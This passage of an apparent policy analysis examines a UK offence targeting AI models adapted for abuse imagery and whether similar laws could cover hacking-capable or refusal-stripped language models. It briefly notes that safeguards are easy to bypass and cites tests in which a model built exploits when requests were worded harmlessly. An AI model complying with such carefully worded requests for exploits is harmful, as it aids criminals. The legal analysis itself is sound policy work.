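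It may be hard to tell what a model is for, because one file of weights looks much like any other. A model trained on one person's face could be intended for a harmless present for a relative or for producing abuse images. Its title and description may reveal its purpose, or the training images may be stored nearby. Otherwise, investigators have to run the model, which can mean creating illegal images, so they need the Act's defence for investigating crime.

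The more serious weakness is that the ban comes late for the victims. By the time the IWF found the 128 models, offenders had already collected pictures of the victims, trained the models and put links to them online. Removing the links does not delete the copies that people have downloaded. The ban can still punish offenders and deter others.

It also leaves out general-purpose image generators. The factsheet says that the offence will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at offenders who adapt models to produce abuse images. The wording mostly supports this, since a developer does not ordinarily make a general model "for use for" abuse images just because somebody could use it that way. Someone who generates abuse images with an unmodified model still breaks the older law on images, but the model remains legal. If general models become better at following any instruction and their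 safeguards stay easy to bypass, fewer offenders will need an adapted model, and the ban will cover less of the problem.

### Could the same approach work for other dangerous models?

British law has long treated hacking tools similarly. It is an offence under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 to make, adapt or supply an "article", including a program or data, intending it to be used for hacking crimes. It is also an offence to supply one believing it is likely to be used for them. A language model fine-tuned to break into computers could plausibly count as an article, whatever it cost to train.

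But the hacking law depends on what a person intended or believed, because security testers need the same tools as criminals. This requirement makes the law much harder to apply to a published model. People who upload models with their refusals removed can say, as Philipp Emanuel Weidmann does, that the model itself shows nothing about how people will use it. Investigators would need other evidence, such as messages to buyers or an advertisement offering help with fraud.

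Banning possession would be even harder to justify. Thousands of people have downloaded models that don't refuse requests, some for research, some to write fiction, and some because they dislike being lectured by a chatbot. Safety researchers also make dangerous versions of models on purpose. OpenAI did so before releasing gpt-oss, and *Deep Ignorance* did so to test its filtering. A possession offence modelled on section 72 would need an exemption for each type of legitimate work, and small research groups would probably find it hardest to get one.

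The nudification offence is a better template for these cases. A law could prohibit selling or publishing a model that a reasonable person would think was adapted for serious crime, and give a defence to suppliers who took reasonable precautions. It could apply to a business that rents out unrestricted models and advertises them to fraudsters, without criminalising its customers or everyone who has removed a model's refusals. Courts would have to decide what precautions are reasonable for someone who publishes weights and cannot control them afterwards. If they decided that no precaution is enough, the law would amount to a ban on publishing weights.

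Even a well-drafted law of this kind would do little about a model that is dangerous before anyone adapts it. In CAISI's tests, for example, GLM-5.2 did not refuse to build exploits when the request sounded harmless. A criminal who words requests carefully can use that model without adapting it, and would have the same file as any security company that uses it.
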